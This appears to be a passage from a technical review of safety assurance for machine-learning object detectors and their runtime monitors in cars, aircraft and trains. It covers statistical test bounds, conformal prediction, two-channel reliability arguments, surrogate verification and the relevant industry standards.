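The theorem behind Perception Simplex guarantees that the LiDAR algorithm detects any upright obstacle that two beams hit. DetectorGuard's certificate guarantees that, for particular objects, the system either outputs a bounding box or raises an alarm if the attacker uses one patch of limited size. Both guarantees are deterministic, so they always hold when their conditions are met, but they do not apply otherwise.

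A developer who needs a failure rate must therefore use road data to estimate how often the conditions fail, for instance because fog absorbs the laser pulses or a black car reflects too little light. If the conditions hold in 99.9% of encounters with an obstacle, the proof does not apply to the remaining one in 1,000.

### Tests without failures

Suppose a monitor fails with probability p each time the car needs it. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is:

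p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a developer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

The trials must be independent, but successive video frames are not. The tests of Perception Simplex's algorithm covered 7,565 obstacles in 16 scenes and found no genuine misses. The miss rate would be at most 0.04% if every obstacle counted as a separate trial, and at most 17% if each scene counted as only one. The right figure lies somewhere between, but the data are not enough to determine it.

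Tests must also resemble real operation. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call testing statistically valid only if each kind of case appears as often as in real use and the method of judging results is sound. They consider such testing feasible down to failure rates of about 1 in 10,000. Aircraft functions whose failure could be catastrophic have a target of one failure in a billion hours, and three billion hours of testing would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists as an open problem how probabilities measured on datasets relate to those in real operation.

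Testing the monitor separately does not reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one of 1,000 encounters. To bring the combined rate down to 1 in 100,000, the monitor may fail on at most 1% of those misses. Showing this takes 300 real misses without a monitor failure, which means about 300,000 encounters. Developers can create misses faster by deleting objects from the detector's list, but deleted objects are on average easier to detect than the ones the detector misses. Such a test would overestimate the performance of a monitor that has trouble with the same hard objects as the detector.

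A network that makes some errors in testing needs a different calculation. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) combines the measured error with a generalisation bound, an allowance for how much worse the network may do on new data, and adds the chance that the computer itself fails. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, give the bound in this form:

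average error in operation < average error in development + ε

The allowance ε shrinks as the dataset grows. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, wrote the report with Daedalean, a company that develops neural vision systems for aircraft. They warn that an average over all conditions can hide weak performance in some of them. If dusk makes up 5% of the scenes, a detector with a 1% overall error rate could fail on 20% of the dusk scenes.

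### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a detector's past errors into a safety margin for its next output. It works with any detector and needs no retraining. For the left edge of a pedestrian's box, the steps are:

1. Collect n labelled pedestrians that played no part in training.
2. For each one, measure how far the predicted edge is from the true edge.
3. Sort the n errors and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the share of failures that the developer will accept.
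4. In operation, add this error as a margin on both sides of the predicted edge.

With 99 pedestrians and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 pixels, the system reports that the true edge lies within 12 pixels of the prediction. A new pedestrian brings the number of errors to 100. If that pedestrian's error is equally likely to occupy any position in the order, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, for a new scene X with true answer Y and reported range C(X):

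P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The argument needs exchangeable data, which means that every order of the old and new examples is equally likely. Independent samples from the same conditions satisfy this requirement. Summer recordings of pedestrians do not satisfy it if the detector is used in snow, because the new errors will tend to rank among the largest. The method does not detect this and still gives the same 12 pixels.

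*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to complete boxes. If each of the four edges is guaranteed at 90%, the whole box is guaranteed at only 60%, because the 10% failure rates allowed on each edge can add up. Requiring 97.5% per edge restores 90% for the box, but makes the margins wider than necessary, since errors on the four edges tend to occur together. The paper uses a correction that accounts for this.

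They also tested whether disagreement within an ensemble could be used directly as the margin. On COCO, the ranges from five Faster R-CNN detectors averaged 12 pixels wide and contained the true box in only 21% of cases, against a target of 90%. The detectors agreed far more closely with one another than with the true boxes. A conformal margin around a single Faster R-CNN was 55 pixels wide and covered 88%.

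Disagreement can still help to set the margin for each box. In another version, Timans and colleagues divided each calibration error by the standard deviation of the members' predictions. In operation, they multiplied the resulting margin by the standard deviation for each new box, so boxes with more disagreement got wider margins. On BDD100K, this version met the 90% target and covered large objects better than a fixed margin did, though its ranges were slightly wider on average.

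The detector may also assign the wrong class, and the margins differ between classes. A first conformal step therefore produces a set of possible labels that contains the right one with 99% probability. The second step uses the widest margin of any class in the set. Together the two steps guarantee coverage of 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%.

None of this protects a pedestrian the detector has missed. Timans and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only detected objects, and they used only predictions with an IoU of at least 0.5. A detector could therefore miss half the people in front of the car and still satisfy the guarantee.

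### Conformal guarantees that count missed objects

Railways were an early application. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the boxes around signals seen from the driver's position until they met a preset probability of success. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applied a more general method, conformal risk control, to the same task. This method limits the average of a chosen loss, which can be a yes-or-no outcome or a fraction, such as the share of objects missed.

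Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extended this to the whole output of a detector. They calibrate the confidence threshold first, and then the box margins and the sets of class labels. In the basic method, λ is the setting to calibrate, Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration image i, and no loss can exceed B. The method chooses the smallest λ for which:

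(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

A larger λ means a more cautious output, such as a lower confidence threshold or a wider margin. Adding B allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. If the images are independent and come from the same conditions, the expected loss on that image is at most α.

One of the losses is 1 if the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are objects in the image, and 0 otherwise. With the risk limited to 2%, the detector DETR had to keep about 26 boxes per COCO image, although these images contain about seven labelled objects on average. The measured risk was 1.9%. This guarantee covers only the number of boxes, so two boxes on a lamp post would offset two missed pedestrians.

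The next step does consider position. It matches each real object to the nearest remaining box and enlarges all the boxes until, on average, at most 5% of the objects in an image extend beyond their matched boxes. A pedestrian without a box of their own counts as a failure unless a neighbouring box grows to cover them, so this method accounts for missed objects, unlike that of Timans and colleagues. The drawback is that the list contains many doubtful boxes, and a monitor that raised an alarm for each of them would be sounding most of the time.

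Andéol and colleagues calibrated on 2,500 images from COCO's validation set and tested on another 2,500 from the same set. They acknowledge that developers may already have used this set to choose between models, which can violate the assumptions. The number of calibration images also limits how strong a guarantee can be. Because of the extra B, α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1) when the largest loss is 1. With 2,500 images, the smallest possible α is 0.04%, and an α of 1 in 100,000 would take at least 99,999 images even if none produced a loss.

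The guarantee is also an average, both over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn and over images. A particular calibration set can therefore give a margin that is too small. With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the true coverage varies across such sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Averaging over images means that easy daytime scenes can offset failures at night. Theorists have shown that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual image without further assumptions. Calibrating separately for day and night would help, but each group would then need enough data of its own.

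Developers can use the same idea to set the threshold of a failure predictor. They record scenes in which the detector failed and choose a threshold that would have caught, say, 95% of them. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) derives a limit for such a monitor when conditions change:

P(missed alarm) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

Here δ is the chosen failure rate, N is the number of calibration cases, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions assign to any event. With δ = 5% and N = 99, the limit is 6% in unchanged conditions and 26% if TV is 0.2. The formula describes how the guarantee weakens as conditions change, but a vehicle cannot measure TV while driving, so it cannot use the formula to decide when to stop relying on the guarantee.

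A guaranteed catch rate also doesn't make a weak monitor useful. TRIM, the LiDAR failure predictor described earlier, had to flag 76% of the harmless frames to catch 95% of the frames with a miss. Conformal calibration could guarantee the 95% catch rate, but it would not reduce the false alarms.

### A reliable channel beside a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to support claims of lower failure rates than testing alone can show. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, and its target was to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have contained no design faults.

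Let a be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and b the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B has a fault is a fixed property of its design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

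The probabilities therefore multiply:

P(both fail) ≤ a × b

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, the result is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing the complete system would take about 300,000 failure-free trials. Supporting the value of a takes only about 3,000, and the rest of the evidence comes from proofs, reviews and tests of the simple channel.

Because b is a degree of belief about one design, the 1 in 100,000 figure is a weighted average of two possibilities. B has a 99% chance of never failing, in which case the two channels never fail together, and a 1% chance of having a fault, in which case the system fails, at worst, once in 1,000 demands. If a manufacturer installs the same surrogate in every car, a fault in its design affects the whole fleet.

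Littlewood and Rushby add a term for causes that could make both channels fail, such as a misunderstanding of the safety requirement. They suggest a cautious value of 1 in 100,000 for this term, which brings the total to about 2 in 100,000. Better channels cannot bring the total below the value of this term. Even if a and b were both 0.0001, the total would be just above 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Povyakalo later showed that engineers who are unsure of a and b can multiply their upper bounds for the two and add their doubts about each bound. If they are 95% confident that a is below 0.001 and 90% confident that b is below 0.01, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100,000.

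### Why a second neural detector does not qualify

A single failure in testing shows that a channel is not perfect. Every detector in this field misses objects in its test set, so b is 1 and the second channel earns no credit under the formula. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) considers it unlikely that any learned model for a real-world task could be "possibly perfect", because its failures are too easy to find.

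A second neural detector can catch many misses, but how much it helps depends on the covariance described earlier, which developers can estimate only by running both detectors on the same scenes. A safety argument that uses a simple surrogate doesn't need the covariance, because it assumes the worst case, in which the main detector misses every object that the surrogate misses.

A geometric LiDAR check is a more plausible candidate because its code is short enough to verify and its task can be stated in a sentence. Even so, b should not be zero, given the geometric error in certified control's safety argument.

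### What "perfect" has to refer to

Perfection here means never failing in the safety-critical way. A proof of correctness does not by itself establish this, because it compares the code with a specification that may be wrong. In a car, the surrogate is perfect only if it detects every obstacle that matters on the road. A LiDAR algorithm that computes correctly but receives no returns from a black car, and so misses it, is not perfect.

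Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitored property, such as a pattern of sensor readings, may match the real event better in some situations than in others. They therefore want engineers to measure this match as a reliability and keep it separate from perfection. For a LiDAR surrogate, the calculation then has two parts:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and the LiDAR's conditions do not hold) + a × b

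Suppose thick fog or an unreflective surface breaks the LiDAR's conditions in one encounter out of 1,000, and the primary detector fails in 10% of those encounters. The first part is then 10 in 100,000, ten times as large as a × b. More work on the proof would barely change the total, so a developer would gain more by keeping the car out of fog or adding a radar.

The product also leaves out false alarms. Either protection system at Sizewell B could shut down the reactor unnecessarily, and a monitor in a car can likewise brake on an empty road. Littlewood and Rushby treat false alarms as a second kind of failure, with its own probability of imperfection. If a false alarm is dangerous and nothing else is known about how often a faulty monitor would raise one, they suggest that this probability might have to be as low as one in a million. Failure-free tests of the monitor can relax that requirement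 to about one in 1,000. The geometric monitors described earlier raise false alarms in tests, so they are already known to be imperfect in this respect, and any claim about their false alarms has to rest on a measured rate.

Two aircraft incidents illustrate the conflict. In 1997 the instrument displays of an Airbus A300 went blank while its pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor had triggered a reset because its designers had specified that roll rates above 40 degrees per second were a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

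In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. Uber suppressed emergency braking in Tempe for the same reason.

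### Transferring a bound from a surrogate to the full system

Verification researchers use surrogates in the laboratory, not in the car. They build a simple model of a complete driving system, prove properties of that model, and measure how far the real system can differ from it.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, describe a traffic scenario by a list of parameters θ, such as the speed of another car, the initial distance and the density of fog. A simulation gives ρ(θ), the smallest distance that the car keeps from other road users. The method then works as follows:

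1. Run the simulation for many values of θ and train a small neural network, f, to predict ρ(θ).
2. Compare f with the simulation on K sampled values and record the largest difference, λ*.
3. Use a verification tool to check that f(θ) − λ* is at least the required distance for every θ in the permitted range.

If the check succeeds, the full system keeps the required distance with probability at least 1 − ε. The sample must be large enough to satisfy:

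ε ≥ (2/K) × (ln(1/η) + 1)

Here 1 − η is the confidence in the result. For ε = 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, K must be at least 1,582. The sample must be random and separate from the runs used to train f, because f is usually closer to the simulation on those runs.

The surrogate gives engineers a map of the parameter space that shows which combinations of speed and distance are dangerous. It does not reduce the number of simulations needed to rule out rare failures. By the formula, bounding the failure rate at 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 800,000 simulations, compared with 300,000 for plain testing in which no failures occur.

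Li and colleagues tested a driving system called LAV in ten simulated cases and verified in three that it kept the required distance of 10 centimetres. A failed check does not always mean danger. In one emergency-braking case, the surrogate predicted a distance of about 5.5 metres at the critical point, but its error margin was 6.9 metres, so the check could not rule out a collision.

LAV also sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no reason, in 26 of 3,000 runs of one scenario and once in 3,000 runs of another. Discarding these runs greatly reduced the error margins, but the guarantee then covers only runs without the fault. In the first scenario, the discarded runs were 0.87% of the total, nearly the whole permitted error of 1%.

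*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses conformal prediction to set the margin between the surrogate and the system. A poor surrogate gets a wide margin, so the result may be "unknown" where a better surrogate would have given "safe" or "unsafe". The method divides regions with an "unknown" result into smaller ones and trains a new surrogate for each, which is often more accurate over the smaller range.

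Both guarantees apply only to the distribution of conditions from which the developers sampled. Suppose thick fog makes up 1% of the simulated runs and the car fails in exactly those runs. A limit of 1% on the failure rate would still hold, but on a route where 20% of trips meet thick fog, the same car would fail on 20% of its trips. The guarantees also apply only to the simulator, and running more simulations cannot reveal whether simulated fog differs from real fog.

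### What the car standards ask

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, rates safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. Its decomposition rules let designers split a requirement between two redundant elements. An ASIL D requirement can become two at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one for which ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the designers must show that the two are sufficiently independent.

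The last combination resembles a neural detector paired with a checkable surrogate that must meet the full ASIL D requirement. The surrogate would have to detect every relevant obstacle on its own, and any shared sensor, computer or brake controller would still have to meet ASIL D. Two neural detectors at ASIL B would need an argument that they are independent, which is hard to support given the evidence on shared errors.

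ISO 26262 also deals only with malfunctions, but a detector can miss a pedestrian while its hardware and software work as designed. This is called a functional insufficiency, and it is covered by another standard, ISO 21448. Car developers therefore need both standards, and satisfying ISO 26262's decomposition rules does not show that the monitor catches enough misses.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) summarise its approach as a four-phase safety lifecycle: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Each phase supplies evidence for an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe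 enough. They note that the specification does not set the safety requirements an AI system must meet. A developer who wants to rely on a monitor must therefore set and justify a permissible miss rate.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, applies to all industries. It sorts AI systems by how directly they affect safety and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. It describes supervision functions, redundancy and ensembles as possible protective measures. It is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Its designated successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

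Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that standards and guidelines gave only high-level principles and left the concrete methods open to interpretation. ISO/PAS 8800 has since added a more detailed process for cars, but developers must choose the numerical limits themselves.

The more errors a second channel shares with the first, the less it should relax those limits. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines an emergency braking system with a single channel, in which the failure of any part disables the whole. A neural network in such a system has to meet a stricter target than one backed by a redundant or diverse channel. Suppose the system is allowed to miss 1 object in 100,000. If a monitor independently catches 99% of the detector's misses, the detector can miss 1 in 1,000. If the monitor catches only 47%, as the two extra detectors did in the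 earlier example with hard and easy objects, the detector can miss only about 1 in 53,000.

### Aviation and the limits of monitoring

Aircraft guidelines for conventional systems already allow a component to be developed less strictly if a monitor checks it. The guidelines rate development from level A, the strictest, downwards. Littlewood and Rushby describe how a level A system can consist of a level C operational channel and a level A monitor. ASTM F3269-17, a technical standard for drones, goes further by allowing a complex function without the usual assurance if a trusted monitor can switch to a trusted recovery controller.

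Cima and colleagues reject this as a general solution for neural networks, and state that EASA does not recognise the ASTM standard as an acceptable means of compliance. They give three main reasons:

- The recovery may be difficult. An aircraft taxiing on the ground can stop, but a runway is a dangerous place to stand still.
- Recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. A monitor that checks whether a detector has missed another aircraft has to find that aircraft itself.
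- The switch between controllers can add failures of its own.

They also point out that even a perfect monitor only detects failures and does not make the network perform its function, so an aircraft with a poor detector and an excellent monitor could spend much of its time in recovery mode. They think that if a monitor becomes very complex, developers would probably get a more reliable system by putting the same effort into the primary function.

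The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Cima and colleagues accept the architecture where a simple monitor and a safe recovery exist. Their example is a neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centre line. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far to one side, if a conventional vision algorithm disagrees with the network, or if the image looks unfamiliar. It is easy to check an aircraft's position relative to a known line by other means, but not easy to check for an unknown aircraft somewhere in the sky.

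For harder tasks, the report calls for a high assurance level for the combination of the neural network, its tracking software and its monitor for unfamiliar inputs, and it does not allow an external safety monitor to lower that level. It leaves open whether future work could justify some credit for an external monitor. The report is not binding, and its disclaimer rules out any expectation about future approvals. Most of its content dates from a project that ended in 2021. EASA opened its first guidance on machine learning for consultation in April 2021. That guidance covered systems that assist humans and was meant to serve as a basis for later formal rules.

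### A driverless train

The German project safe.trAIn worked out how to argue for the safety of a neural obstacle detector on a driverless regional train. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the railway safety and reliability standard, EN 50126, does not address the development of learned models, and the 2023 software standard, EN 50716, describes the challenges of AI only in general terms in an annex.

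The project therefore started from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", including poor labels, lack of robustness and drifting data. For each concern, the method requires engineers to do the following:

1. Break the concern down into goals for the particular train and its surroundings.
2. Turn each goal into a requirement that someone can check, with a threshold where possible.
3. Choose a test or a protective measure and assign it to a phase of development or operation.
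4. Add the result to the safety case.

The thresholds are the weak point because experts have to set them by judgment. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that this is necessary because a concern's effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear, and they recommend a team of railway specialists, safety engineers and AI specialists.

The project found suitable methods for most concerns, but its safety case was incomplete because it could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of them: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in rare cases, uncertainty, and data drift. The last three require dependable runtime monitoring to recognise scenes unlike the training data, flag doubtful outputs, and detect a fall in performance during operation, respectively. The project did not work on uncertainty, and it had not applied the published methods for drift to its train.

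### SAFEXPLAIN

The European project SAFEXPLAIN, which began in October 2022, designed software architectures for AI in cars, trains and spacecraft. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the official account of the project's first 18 months, distinguishes these architectures by the role of the learned software, which may provide additional safety information, help manage safety, or carry out the safety function itself. Each role requires a different level of integrity.

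The project's monitoring tools address three separate questions: whether the input differs from the training data, whether the model is reliable on familiar inputs, and whether the input contains enough information. The official account illustrates the first with a dog in front of a system trained only on people, and the third with overlapping objects. A pedestrian almost hidden by a parked van would pose the same problem.

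In July 2025 the SAFEXPLAIN project presented a demonstrator with separate components for inference, supervision and diagnosis. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes its use in docking two spacecraft, where the AI identifies the target and estimates its position. The AI influences the decision but does not determine it alone, and the platform monitors for drift and sensor faults. The planned car version supports assisted braking. The project's partners described the result as "safe by construction", but neither account reports how many errors the supervision catches or how many false alarms it raises.
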